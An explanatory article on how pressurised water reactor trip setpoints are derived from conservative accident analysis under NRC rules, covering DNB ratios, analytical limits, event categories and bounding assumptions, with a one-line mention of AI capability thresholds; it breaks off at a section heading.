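# How reactor trip limits are derived from conservative accident analysis, and how AI trigger levels compare

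## What is an analytical limit?

A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically when certain measured quantities, such as its power or coolant pressure, reach set values. In this shutdown, called a reactor trip or scram, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Before a plant may operate, its designers must calculate how it would respond to a long list of upsets and accidents. The analytical limit is the value at which they assume each trip signal comes in those calculations. It is acceptable if the calculations show that the fuel and the coolant circuit stay within their own limits. Because no instrument reads perfectly, the instrument in the plant is set to a more cautious value, called the trip setpoint.

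Most of the examples below come from the United States and from pressurised water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, particularly those made by Westinghouse.

### Heat, water and pressure

A pressurised water reactor makes its heat in pellets of uranium dioxide, which are sealed in long zirconium alloy tubes called cladding. A tube with its pellets is a fuel rod. Neutrons split uranium nuclei in the pellets, and each split releases heat and more neutrons. Water flows up between the rods and carries the heat to the steam generators, where the heat passes through thin metal tubes into a separate body of water, which boils to make steam for the turbine. The water in the reactor circuit is very hot but stays liquid because a tank called the pressuriser keeps the circuit under high pressure. For the McGuire plant in North Carolina, the licence document *Reactor Trip System Instrumentation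 Trip Setpoints* (1988) gives a normal pressure of 2,235 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, here about 154 bar) and a reference average water temperature at full power of 588.2 °F (309 °C).

A boiling water reactor boils water in its core and sends the steam straight to the turbine, without a steam generator. During a trip, pressure drives its control rods into the core, whereas those of a pressurised water reactor fall in by gravity, according to Wikipedia's *Reactor protection system*.

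Three barriers keep the radioactive products of fission from escaping: the cladding, the metal boundary of the coolant circuit, and the containment building. Trips mainly protect the first two.

A fuel rod normally sheds its heat easily. Where its surface is slightly hotter than the boiling point of water, small bubbles form, break away and stir the water around them. This is nucleate boiling, and it is harmless. If the surface gives off too much heat, bubbles form faster than they can leave and merge into a film of steam, which is called departure from nucleate boiling (DNB). Steam carries heat away much less effectively than water, so the temperature of the cladding rises sharply. The hot zirconium in the cladding reacts with water and turns into a weaker oxide. The cladding may then fail and release radioactive material into the coolant, according to *Reactor Core Safety Limits (SLs)*,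 the document that explains the safety limits of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor.

Analysts express the distance to this point as the DNB ratio, or DNBR:

DNBR = heat flux that would cause DNB ÷ actual local heat flux

Heat flux is the heat that leaves a given area of rod surface each second. If DNB would occur at 180 units and the rod gives off 100, the ratio is 1.8. If power rises by 20% and nothing else changes, the ratio falls to 180 ÷ 120, or 1.5. In a real upset, the heat flux at which DNB occurs usually changes too, because it is lower when the water is hotter or slower. A rod can therefore come close to DNB without any increase in power, for instance when the coolant pumps stop.

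The lowest permitted ratio is somewhat above 1, the value that would mark the onset of DNB if the formula for the top number were exact. Engineers fit that formula to experiments on heated rods, and the measurements scatter around it. For the AP1000, there must be at least a 95 percent probability, at a 95 percent confidence level, that the hottest rod in the core does not reach DNB. The probability allows for the scatter, and the confidence level allows for having to estimate the scatter from a limited number of tests.

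DNB damages the fuel rod from outside, but too much power can also damage it from within. Uranium dioxide conducts heat poorly, so the centre of a pellet runs far hotter than its rim, and the material melts at roughly 2,800 °C. A melting pellet expands and can push on the cladding until the cladding breaks. The temperature at the centre depends mainly on the linear heat rate, which is the power produced per unit of rod length. Good cooling at the surface helps only a little, because most of the temperature difference lies inside the pellet.

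The danger to the coolant circuit is excess pressure. If the turbine suddenly stops taking steam, the circuit can't shed its heat, so the water expands and the pressure rises. The AP1000 circuit has a design pressure of 2,485 psig (171 bar). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers code allows the pressure to exceed this by 10 percent in a transient, which gives a safety limit of 2,733.5 psig. Before the plant first receives fuel, its builders test the circuit with water at 125 percent of design pressure, so a sound circuit should not burst at 110 percent. *Reactor Core Safety Limits (SLs)* nevertheless warns that pressure above the limit may cause the circuit to fail immediately. If fuel cladding has also failed, radioactive material could then enter the containment.

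Operators have one hour to correct the pressure and shut down if the reactor is operating. They have only five minutes to correct it if the reactor is already shut down, because the vessel may be colder and its steel less ductile.

### What a trip can and cannot do

Electric coils hold the control rods above the core. To trip the reactor, the protection system opens circuit breakers that cut the current to the coils, and the rods fall in. The rods absorb neutrons, and the chain reaction dies away. An accidental loss of power to the coils also shuts the reactor down.

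The *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes four separate sensors for each quantity that can cause a trip. Two of the four must pass the setpoint to cause a trip, so one faulty sensor cannot shut the plant down alone or prevent the other three from doing so. The breakers are also arranged in four groups, two of which must act.

A reactor keeps producing heat after a trip because the products of fission are radioactive, and the control rods cannot stop their decay. This decay heat is about 6 to 7 percent of the earlier power right after shutdown and a little over 1 percent an hour later. In a reactor that produces 3,400 megawatts of heat, that is more than 200 megawatts right after shutdown. Other systems have to remove the heat for days or longer. A trip also cannot close a broken pipe or replace lost water.

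A trip also takes time to work. The sensor, the electronics, the breakers and the falling rods each add a delay, and the fuel pellets keep releasing stored heat for some seconds afterwards. The trip signal therefore has to come before the point of damage.

Each needless reactor trip stops the supply of electricity and puts the plant through a rapid change of state, so the reactor should not trip at every slight disturbance. Westinghouse considered this when it designed the AP1000's trip on low pump speed. Because the speed is measured directly, the plant can keep running through many brief dips in voltage or frequency that do not threaten a safety limit. A trip value has to lie between the levels reached in ordinary disturbances and the levels that cause damage, and that range is sometimes narrow.

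### From damage to setpoint

The protection system in a power reactor measures neutron flux, pressure, temperature, flow and water level. It does not measure DNB or the temperature at the centre of a pellet, so engineers translate the damage they want to prevent into bounds on the kinds of quantities it does measure. These bounds are the safety limits. The safety limit for the coolant circuit is simply a pressure. The core needs a less direct limit, which in the AP1000 is a set of curves of power, pressure and coolant inlet temperature within which the DNBR stays high enough and the pellets do not melt.

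The analytical limit comes next, and the setpoint in the instrument comes last. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the analytical limit the "analytic limit" and defines it as the limit of the process variable at which a safety action begins. Westinghouse calls it the safety analysis limit. *Westinghouse Generic Setpoint Methodology* (Tuley, 2012) defines it as the value at which the plant's safety analysis assumes that a trip or other protective action starts.

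The trip on high neutron flux is an example. Detectors outside the core measure the neutrons that escape from it. Their signal rises almost as soon as the power does, while the coolant temperature lags behind. For Westinghouse plants, analysts commonly assume that this trip occurs at 118 percent of rated power, and technicians commonly set the instrument to trip at 109 percent.

| Level | Meaning | High neutron flux trip |
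| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical damage | A steam film on a rod, or a molten pellet centre | Depends on local power and on the state of the coolant |
| Safety limit | Bound on process variables that keeps a barrier intact | Curves of power, pressure and temperature |
| Analytical limit | Value at which analysts assume the trip signal | Commonly 118 percent of rated power |
| Trip setpoint | Value in the instrument | Commonly 109 percent |
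| Normal full power | Highest power at which the plant may run steadily | 100 percent |

In a fast event, the power passes 118 percent before the rods are fully inserted, and it may peak well above that. The analysts have to show that the fuel survives the peak, so 118 percent is not the power at which fuel begins to fail. They also have to show that the fuel survives a slow rise that stops just short of 118 percent and never causes this trip, unless another trip shuts the reactor down first.

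The limit also depends on the rest of the plant. A core at 115 percent power may be safe at normal pressure and flow but unsafe at reduced flow, and the flux detectors cannot distinguish the two cases. The high flux trip therefore protects the core only in combination with other trips and with limits on normal operation. One of these other trips, the "overpower delta-T" trip, calculates power from the rise in coolant temperature across the core. At McGuire, it guards against molten fuel pellets and excessive strain in the cladding, and it backs up the high flux trip. The AP1000 also has a second high flux trip with a lower setpoint for startup, when even modest power would be abnormal. Operators may block this trip once power exceeds about 10 percent, but the one with the higher setpoint is always active.

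The gap between 118 and 109 percent allows for instrument error. A sensor drifts between calibrations, the test equipment has its own errors, and the detectors' reading shifts when the pattern of neutrons in the core changes. Tuley combines the independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, because they will rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction. Errors of 1, 2 and 2 percent then total 3 percent rather than 5. Errors with a known direction, such as the effect of accident heat on a sensor, are added in full. The result should cover the true error with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence. The gap between the analytical limit and the setpoint must be at least as large as this result, and any excess is margin. Tuley's worked example is the automatic start of emergency water injection on low pressure. The analysis assumes that injection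 starts at 1,740 psig, and the setpoint is 1,850 psig. The setpoint is above the analytical limit because the danger here is low pressure. The gap is 110 psi on an instrument that covers 800 psi, or 13.8 percent of its span. Westinghouse chooses the setpoint by engineering judgement or keeps a value that has worked well in the past, then checks that the margin is not negative.

### The legal basis

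A company that wants to operate a reactor in the United States must submit a safety analysis report, a document of many volumes that describes the site and the plant and explains why the plant is safe. Its chapters follow a standard order. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the contents of the application for the NuScale small reactor. In that application, Chapter 7 presumably covers instruments, Chapter 15 is titled "Transient and Accident Analyses", and Chapter 16 contains the technical specifications, the operating limits that become part of the licence.

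Analysts use the analytical limits in Chapter 15. For each upset or accident the chapter covers, they calculate how power, temperature and pressure change from second to second, with the trip signal at its assumed value. They then compare the worst result with an acceptance criterion, which is the outcome that regulators will accept for that kind of event. The chapter normally records the assumed trip values, so an engineer who wants to know why a setpoint has its value can start there and work forward to the instrument.

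Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications*, which dates from 1968, also requires that the technical specifications derive from the analyses in the safety analysis report. The specifications must include safety limits and "limiting safety system settings", which are the settings of the automatic protective devices. Where a safety limit exists for a variable, the operator must choose the setting so that automatic action corrects the situation before the variable passes that limit. The regulation prescribes what each trip setting must achieve but leaves its value to the analysis.

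If a plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and investigate the cause, and may not restart until the NRC agrees. If the protection system fails to work as it should but the plant stays within its safety limits, the operator must take appropriate action, which may include a shutdown. In both cases the operator must record the cause and what it did to prevent a recurrence.

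Section 50.36 also requires the starting values assumed in an accident analysis, such as pressure or temperature, to become operating limits if the accident threatens one of the barriers. In the NRC's example, if the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig, the technical specifications will impose a limit of 1,325 psig. Without this rule, a plant could drift into a state that nobody had analysed, and no calculation would support its trip values.

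The General Design Criteria underlie Section 50.36. They are numbered requirements that the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted in *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. Three of them apply directly to trips. Criterion 10, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 50 App A*, requires designers to give the core and its cooling, control and protection systems "appropriate margin", so that the fuel stays within its design limits in normal operation and in anticipated operational occurrences. Such occurrences are upsets that a plant should expect at least once in its life, such as a sudden stop of the turbine. Criterion 15 sets a similar requirement for the pressure boundary of the coolant circuit. Criterion 20 requires a protection system that acts automatically to keep the fuel within its limits during these upsets, and that also detects accidents and starts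 the equipment to deal with them.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, to let applicants deviate from the General Design Criteria without the formal exemption they now need. The change was still a proposal in early October 2026, and the analyses in existing licences are based on the current criteria.

Developers of advanced AI systems also state limits, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or stop, so it makes sense to compare how the two kinds of limit are set.

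## Which events are analysed, and what outcome is acceptable?

The calculations in Chapter 15 begin with a list of things that could go wrong. NRC staff check the list and the results against the Standard Review Plan, a manual for reviewers that dates from 1975. The most recent final version of Section 15.0, which introduces the part on transients and accidents, is the NRC's *Introduction* (2007). The plan is not a regulation, so an applicant may depart from it, but must identify each difference and explain why its own approach also meets the regulations.

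Each entry on the list is an initiating event, meaning the first failure or error, such as a valve that closes by mistake or a pump that stops. Applicants sort these events by how often they are expected to happen and by what they do to the plant.

### Sorting by frequency

The more frequent events are anticipated operational occurrences (AOOs), which are expected to happen at least once in a plant's life. The NRC's examples include a turbine trip, a loss of grid power, the accidental withdrawal of a group of control rods, and a single operator error. A postulated accident is an event that is not expected during the plant's life, such as a complete break of the largest coolant pipe or the sudden seizure of a coolant pump.

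Many existing plants use an older scheme from the American Nuclear Society, which has four plant conditions. Condition I is normal operation. Condition II events are expected to happen several times in a plant's life, Condition III events may happen during its life, and Condition IV events are the postulated accidents. The society withdrew its standards in 1998, but the NRC still applies these categories to plants whose licences rely on them. The 2007 plan treats Conditions II and III together as AOOs, which can change the outcome a plant has to achieve. For example, a small pipe break is allowed to damage a small fraction of the fuel if it counts as a Condition III event, but the fuel has to stay within the normal DNBR limit if the break counts as an AOO.

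Neither scheme defines its categories by numerical frequency, but some designers do. GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.2* (2025), part of the safety report for a small boiling water reactor, sets the lower frequency limit for AOOs at once in 100 reactor-years. An event at that limit has about a 45 percent chance of happening at least once in a plant that runs for 60 years. Accidents range from once in 100 to once in 100,000 reactor-years, and rarer events are classed as design extension conditions.

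GE Hitachi applies these boundaries to whole sequences of failures. Suppose an upset happens once in ten years, and the system meant to deal with it fails once in 100 demands. The two together happen about once in 1,000 years, so the company analyses the combination as an accident. It makes some deliberate exceptions, such as treating all losses of coolant as accidents, even those expected less than once in 100,000 years.

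### Sorting by effect

The second sorting uses seven types. The table gives examples of each, mostly for pressurised water reactors.

| Type | Example of an AOO | Example of a postulated accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too much heat removal by the steam side | Feedwater arrives too cold | Main steam pipe breaks |
| Too little heat removal by the steam side | Turbine trips | Feedwater pipe breaks |
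| Less coolant flow through the core | Coolant pumps lose power | A coolant pump seizes |
| Change in reactivity or in the distribution of power | Control rods withdraw by mistake | Coolant pressure ejects a control rod from the core |
| Too much coolant | Emergency injection starts without need | None among the NRC's examples |
| Too little coolant | A relief valve opens by mistake | A large coolant pipe breaks |
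| Release from another part of the plant | None among the NRC's examples | A fuel assembly falls during handling |

Events of one type push the plant in the same direction, so analysts can compare them and look for the worst, called the limiting case. The NRC's guide for applicants, *Transient and Accident Analyses*, explains that only the limiting cases need a full calculation. For any other event, the applicant can explain why it considers the event milder and refer to the analysis of the worse one. The applicant also has to identify the events whose outcome depends on the fuel design, because it must analyse those again for every fuel cycle.

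If two valves could each block the same steam pipe, the one that closes faster will generally cause the higher pressure. The comparison is harder for the BWRX-300, which has fast valves next to the turbine and slower isolation valves close to the reactor. When the fast valves close, steam can still escape to the condenser through bypass valves upstream of them. The isolation valves are upstream of the bypass, so closing one cuts off that route for the steam in its line. GE Hitachi could not tell from this reasoning alone which event was worse, so it kept both as potentially limiting.

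The NRC tells its reviewers to look closely when an applicant claims that an anticipated operational occurrence (AOO) of one type is milder than an accident of another type, and to expect more justification than for a comparison within one type.

A plant usually has more than one limiting case, because one event may produce the highest pressure, another the lowest DNBR and a third the largest release of radioactive material. A trip also protects against several events, so its analytical limit must work for the most demanding of them. That event can change if the plant gets new fuel or a higher power rating.

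### Why one event needs several calculations

A single event can threaten more than one barrier, and the worst assumptions for one barrier may be mild for another. In the NRC's example, a turbine trip, analysts calculate one case to find the highest pressure in the coolant circuit and another to find the smallest thermal margin in the core.

A turbine trip needs more than one case because the pressuriser sprays affect both the highest pressure and the lowest DNBR. The sprays can limit the rise in pressure by condensing some of the steam in the pressuriser, so analysts assume that they do not work when finding the highest pressure. But higher pressure also makes DNB less likely, because water boils at a higher temperature. To find the lowest DNBR, analysts therefore assume that the sprays do work, so that the coolant heats up while its pressure stays lower.

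Each calculation describes a version of a turbine trip that makes one particular criterion hard to meet, rather than the most likely course of the event. The plant must meet the criterion in both calculations with the same protection system trip values.

### How much harm is acceptable

The rarer an event is, the more harm it is allowed to do, and frequent events are allowed very little. The NRC expresses this in terms of risk, defined as frequency multiplied by consequences, which should be about the same for every event on the list. An event that happens once in 10,000 years could therefore have consequences 1,000 times as severe as one that happens once in ten years.

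In practice, reviewers use one set of criteria for AOOs and a looser set for postulated accidents, rather than calculating this product for each event. A turbine trip that happens every few years has to meet the same criteria as an upset that happens once in the life of the plant, so the risk is only roughly constant. Whether an event is classed as an AOO or a postulated accident also matters a great deal.

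| Subject | AOO | Postulated accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure | Below 110 percent of design in the coolant circuit and the main steam system | Within acceptable design limits, with brittle as well as ductile failure considered |
| Fuel | DNBR above the 95/95 limit, or critical power ratio above its limit in a boiling water reactor; pellet centres below melting point | Analysts count any rod that fails the AOO limit as broken |
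| Dose outside the plant | No separate figure in the 2007 plan | Within the guidelines of 10 CFR Part 100 |
| Escalation | Must not become an accident without another, independent fault, or disable the coolant circuit or containment as a barrier | Must not disable the systems needed to deal with it |

The rule on escalation follows from the risk principle. If a common upset could turn into an accident by itself, the accident would happen as often as the upset. An unneeded start of emergency injection, for example, could fill the pressuriser with water. If the water forced open a relief valve built for steam, the valve might stick open and the plant would lose coolant.

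Fuel rods may fail in an accident, but the number matters because failed rods contribute to the radioactive release. Analysts calculate the dose this release would give a person at the edge of the site. For older plants, Part 100 sets the guideline at 25 rem (0.25 sievert) to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid over the first two hours.

Losses of coolant have additional criteria, which come from Section 50.46 of the regulations. In a large pipe break, most of the water leaves the core within seconds and the rods dry out. No trip value could keep the DNBR above its limit. The criteria therefore concern the state of the cladding until emergency water covers the core again, and the cooling of the core afterwards:

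- The cladding must not get hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C).
- Oxidation must not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's original thickness at any point.
- The reaction of cladding with water or steam must not produce more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
- The emergency system must keep the core at an acceptably low temperature and remove decay heat for as long as necessary.

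The first two limits, on cladding temperature and oxidation, are linked because zirconium reacts faster with steam as it gets hotter. The reaction also gives off heat, so at very high temperatures it can speed itself up. Oxidation makes the cladding brittle, so the shock of cold emergency water may shatter a badly oxidised rod, and the fragments may block the flow of water. A typical cladding tube is a little under 0.6 mm thick, so the 17 percent limit corresponds to about a tenth of a millimetre. The hydrogen limit is needed because hydrogen can burn or explode in the containment.

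### Where the DNBR limit comes from

Most of these criteria are proxies for the damage they are meant to prevent. A rod that reaches DNB fails only if its cladding then gets hot enough to soften or melt. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a draft handbook the NRC published in 2019, Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues explain that the agency has long accepted margin to DNB as one way to show that fuel avoids damage. Analysts who use this margin do not have to calculate how long a rod could survive under a film of steam, but the plant may have to stay below a power that its fuel could withstand for a short time.

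Engineers obtain the limit from experiments. They build a bundle of electrically heated rods with the same dimensions and spacer grids as the real fuel, and pump water through it at a chosen pressure, flow and inlet temperature. They raise the power until a rod's temperature jumps, and record the heat flux. After many tests under different conditions, they fit a formula that predicts the heat flux at which DNB occurs.

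To find out how far the measurements scatter around the formula, they divide the measured heat flux in each test by the predicted one. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the limit is:

DNBR limit = 1 ÷ (m − k × s)

Here m is the average of the ratios and s is their standard deviation. The factor k comes from statistical tables and is larger when there are fewer tests.

Suppose that 200 tests give an average of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.08. For 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence, k is about 1.84. The average minus k standard deviations is 1.00 − 0.147, or 0.853, and the limit is 1 ÷ 0.853, or 1.17. With only 20 tests, k would be about 2.40 and the limit would rise to 1.24. With 200 tests, a rod with a calculated DNBR of exactly 1.17 has at least a 95 percent chance of being below the heat flux that causes DNB. The criterion applies to the hottest rod, so nearly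 all the others are further from the limit.

The statistics are valid only for conditions like those in the tests. Kaizer and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to look for ranges of pressure, flow or temperature with few measurements, and for ranges in which the formula tends to err on the unsafe side. An overall average can hide such a range. Reviewers also need evidence that a formula based on steady conditions still works in a transient, when power and flow change from second to second.

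Boiling water reactors use a different ratio, the critical power ratio. This is the power at which some point in a fuel assembly would lose effective cooling, divided by the assembly's actual power. Under the NRC's limit, at least 99.9 percent of the rods in the core must keep effective cooling during normal operation and AOOs. In a core with 50,000 rods, up to 50 could lose effective cooling.

### Is the list complete?

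Nobody can prove that an event list is complete. The 2007 plan requires only that the list represent "a sufficiently broad spectrum" of events, and it relies heavily on precedent. The NRC gives applicants a list of typical events and expects those with new designs to consider whether to add others. Applicants must also consider problems that have occurred at existing plants, with a cutoff six months before they apply. The NRC's examples include control rods that did not insert properly and debris that clogged emergency pump strainers.

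The NRC's *Introduction* (2023), a draft of a new version, goes further and would require reviewers to make sure that the applicant has carried out a "systematic and comprehensive search" for events, based on the features of the particular plant and site.

In GE Hitachi's search, for example, engineers go through the plant's functions and consider how equipment could fail and what mistakes people could make. They cover every operating mode and every source of radioactivity, including those outside the core. A probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates the frequency of chains of failures, then adds combinations that the first search missed. Early on, the engineers estimate frequencies from the outline design, similar older designs and operating experience, and they revise the list of events as the design develops.

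Sorting events by their effect offers some protection against gaps in the list. A plant can fail in many ways, but a failure can disturb the core only by changing the heat removal, the flow, the reactivity or the amount of coolant. A trip on high pressure works the same way whatever caused the pressure to rise. Omitting an event from the list may therefore do no harm if its effect is no worse than that of an event the analysts considered.

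This argument fails if the missing event is faster or more severe than the limiting case, or if it also disables the protection. Operating experience has led the NRC to require plants to address some events that designers had not fully considered because they thought them too unlikely. One is an AOO in which the reactor fails to trip. Another is a station blackout, in which a plant loses both its supply from the grid and its emergency generators. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami disabled the emergency power of several reactors, and the NRC later adopted a rule on the loss of all alternating current power.

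The regulator's answer is therefore fairly strong for a plant that resembles many others, because decades of operation have tested their event lists, but it is weaker for a new kind of plant. The NRC acknowledges this in the draft, where it states that the General Design Criteria set minimum requirements for plants similar to those that existed when it adopted the criteria, and that these may not be sufficient for some water-cooled plants, especially advanced designs or those on unusual sites. A systematic search helps, but the people doing it can still overlook a failure or misjudge how often it will happen.

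### The draft revision of 2023

The rest of the draft, which would become Revision 4, mostly reorganises the existing guidance, and the NRC affirms in it that the 2007 version is technically sound. The draft would remove the older criteria for Conditions II, III and IV, but reviewers would still judge existing plants by the categories in their licences. It would also add events beyond the design basis as a third category alongside AOOs and postulated accidents, and analysts would typically use realistic assumptions for these events.

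A table would replace the separate lists of criteria. The pressure limit would change from 110 percent of design pressure to service levels in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers code, Level B for AOOs and the looser Level C for accidents. The table would also add a limit on radioactive releases in AOOs and require the core to remain in a known, coolable state after an accident. The loss-of-coolant criteria would stay as they are.

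The draft also adds a requirement for advanced reactors with passive safety systems, which work by natural forces such as gravity. These reactors would have to reach a safe, stable state and stay there for at least 72 hours without help from operators or from power supplies that are not part of the safety systems. The site would need enough equipment and supplies for seven days.

The NRC's *Proposed Revision to Standard Review Plan Section 15.0* (2023) asked for comments by October 2 of that year and said that the agency intended to issue a final version afterwards. The NRC then reopened the comment period for 30 days. Its public list of revisions, *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, still shows Revision 4 as a draft, but was last updated in October 2023. There is no sign of a final version since then, so the 2007 revision is probably still current.

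In March 2026, the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary alternative set of licensing rules for new reactors. Probabilistic risk assessment mostly supplements the analysis under the existing rules, but is central under Part 53, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*. TerraPower has already used a method that underlies the new rules to identify the design-basis events for its Wyoming reactor, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

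## What is assumed about the plant and its failures?

The outcome of a turbine trip depends on the state of the plant when the turbine stops and on which equipment works afterwards. Analysts must specify both before they start a calculation. They choose conditions and failures that make the acceptance criterion hard to meet, so that a reactor trip at the analytical limit still protects the plant when conditions are unfavorable and equipment fails.

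### The starting state

Even at steady full power, a plant's pressure and temperature fluctuate slightly around their normal values, control systems don't correct deviations below a certain size, and instruments have measurement errors. AREVA and EDF's *Plant Characteristics taken into account in the Accident Analyses* (2012), part of the British safety report for a large pressurised water reactor called the EPR, combines these effects into one maximum error for each quantity. Analysts then add the error to the normal value or subtract it, whichever gives the worse result.

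The *AP1000 Design Control Document* gives the following values for full power. The pressures are absolute (psia), so 2,250 psia is the same as the 2,235 psig at McGuire.

| Quantity | Normal value | Allowance | Extreme starting values | Worse end for DNB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 3,415 MW | 2 percent | 3,483 MW | High |
| Average coolant temperature | 573.6 °F | +6.5 or −7.0 °F | 566.6 and 580.1 °F | High |
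| Coolant pressure | 2,250 psia | 50 psi either way | 2,200 and 2,300 psia | Low |
| Coolant flow in each loop | 149,900 gallons per minute | 10 percent of steam generator tubes plugged | 148,000 gallons per minute | Low |

The allowance for power covers the error in measuring it. Operators calculate the reactor's power from the flow and temperature of the feedwater and the pressure of the steam, and they adjust the neutron detectors daily to match. Westinghouse claims that the AP1000's feedwater instruments are accurate enough to limit the error to 1 percent, but it assumes 2 percent in every analysis except the one for a large pipe break, where it assumes 1 percent. NRC staff found no description of the instruments and asked for one. Westinghouse replied that the plants would measure the flow with ultrasound, a method the NRC had already approved elsewhere. The staff accepted the 1 percent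 figure on condition that each plant's owner calculates the actual error before loading fuel and confirms that it is no larger than assumed.

The lower flow in the table allows for operators plugging steam generator tubes that leak or have become too thin, which leaves the water fewer paths. AREVA and EDF assume a flow of 27,185 cubic metres per hour in each loop of the EPR, 4 percent below their best estimate. They also assume that 5.5 percent of the water bypasses the fuel, compared with a best estimate of about 3.5 percent. Together, these assumptions leave about 6 percent less water to cool the rods.

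Analysts also have to assume a power distribution within the core, because the hottest rod determines the DNBR. For the EPR, they use the worst distribution that can occur in normal operation, at the thresholds where the monitoring system alerts the operators.

For most events that threaten DNB, Westinghouse starts the analysis from normal power, temperature and pressure and uses a statistical method, explained in a later section, to build the errors into the DNBR limit. In most other analyses, it adds the errors directly to the starting values.

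### Finding the worse end

For DNB, a low starting pressure is worse, as explained earlier. For the highest pressure in the coolant circuit, the worse starting pressure is less obvious, because a high one is closer to both the limit and the trip. The AP1000 analyses assume that the high pressure trip condition is reached at 2,460 psia and that the rods begin to fall 2 seconds later.

A simplified example shows how the lower starting pressure can be worse. Suppose the pressure after a turbine trip rises by 5*t*² psi, where *t* is the time in seconds, and no relief or safety valve opens. From 2,300 psia, the pressure reaches the trip value after 5.7 seconds and is 2,593 psia when the rods begin to fall. From 2,200 psia, the pressure takes 7.2 seconds to reach the trip value. It is rising faster by then, so it is 2,624 psia when the rods begin to fall.

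The result reverses if a different trip shuts the reactor down at a fixed time. If the rods began to fall after 7 seconds in both cases, the pressure would be 2,545 psia from the higher start and 2,445 psia from the lower one. Which starting pressure is worse depends on which trip acts first and on how the pressure rises, so analysts have to try both ends of the starting range.

Full power is not always the worst starting power either. Westinghouse analyzes accidental control rod withdrawal during operation from 10, 60 and 100 percent power. Its analysis of a broken steam pipe starts with the reactor shut down but still hot. The danger is that escaping steam cools the reactor water, which can restart the chain reaction. A steam generator in the EPR holds 107 tonnes of water at zero power and 77 tonnes at full power, so a break at zero power can remove more heat. At zero power, the fuel also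 produces less heat to offset the cooling.

The cold water from the affected steam generator enters the reactor vessel through one loop. How far it mixes with the water from the other loops is uncertain. AREVA and EDF assume either that 86 percent of the water from each loop stays in its own quarter of the core or that the water mixes completely, whichever is worse in each case.

### Feedback from the water and the fuel

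A change in temperature also changes the reactor's power by changing its reactivity, which describes whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. At zero reactivity the chain reaction is steady, and at plus 1 percent each generation of neutrons is about 1 percent larger than the last.

Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium more easily. When the water gets hotter, it expands and slows fewer neutrons, so reactivity falls. But reactor water also contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons. Expansion pushes some of the boron out of the core along with the water, which partly cancels the drop in reactivity. Fresh fuel needs more boron to limit its reactivity, so the feedback is weaker early in a fuel cycle than at the end. In an EPR with uranium fuel at full power, the boron concentration falls from about 485 parts per million to 10 over the cycle.

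AREVA and EDF express this feedback as the change in reactivity for each gram per cubic centimetre of water density. They give realistic values of 0.09 early in the cycle and 0.32 at the end, but their analyses use 0 and 0.515, a range more than twice as wide. Westinghouse uses 0 and 0.470 for the AP1000. At 0.470, a fall in density of 0.01 grams per cubic centimetre, which takes a temperature rise of 4 to 5 °C, reduces reactivity by 0.47 percent, while at 0 the same fall has no effect.

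Which value is worse depends on whether the event heats or cools the water:

| Event | Effect on the water | Feedback assumed for the AP1000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of normal feedwater | Heats it | None |
| Too much feedwater | Cools it | Strongest |
| Turbine trip | Heats it | Both extremes |
| Control rods withdraw at power | Heats it | Both extremes |

Feedback would reduce the power when the coolant heats up, so analysts leave it out of those cases. They assume the strongest feedback when the coolant cools, because it then raises the power. They analyze the control rod event both ways because strong feedback slows the rise in power, which can delay the trip and give the coolant more time to heat up.

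The fuel has a separate feedback called the Doppler effect. Hot uranium absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which restrains a rise in power. But after a trip, the fuel cools and the effect reverses. In the AP1000 analyses, the Doppler effect changes reactivity by between 0.84 and 1.6 percent from zero to full power. For an event that raises the power, such as too much feedwater, Westinghouse assumes the weakest Doppler effect. For a loss of coolant flow, it assumes the strongest, because the cooling fuel then counteracts the control rods more and the power falls more slowly.

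Westinghouse acknowledges that some of these combinations could not occur in a real core. Using them saves work because a single calculation can cover the whole fuel cycle. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2007) tells reviewers to check that the range of values is broad enough for the expected fuel cycles. If a new core stays within the range, the old result still applies.

### Slow rods and a stuck rod

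Analysts also assume a weaker trip than they expect. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* assumes that the rods take 2.47 seconds to fall through the first 85 percent of their travel while any coolant pumps are running, or 2.09 seconds if all the pumps are slowing down. Plant staff must test the actual drop times.

A falling rod absorbs few neutrons until it reaches the part of the core that produces most of the power. The analysts therefore usually assume the power is concentrated near the bottom, so the rods have little effect at first. Power concentrates there only occasionally, when xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, is unevenly distributed. The analysts also assume the trip reduces reactivity by 4 percent in total, which is less than the reduction calculated for the rods.

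Analysts assume that the most effective control rod fails to fall and stays fully out of the core, which provides the margin for stuck rods that General Design Criteria 26 and 27 require. They identify this rod by calculating how much shutdown reactivity the core would lose without each rod in turn. AREVA and EDF apply the same rule when they calculate how much boron keeps the EPR shut down as it cools, counting every rod except one.

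The stuck rod matters most when a steam pipe breaks. The water in the reactor cools, which adds reactivity, and any return of power is concentrated near the stuck rod because the fuel there has less neutron absorber around it. Analysts assume the stuck rod in addition to the single failure described below.

### Helpful systems that receive no credit

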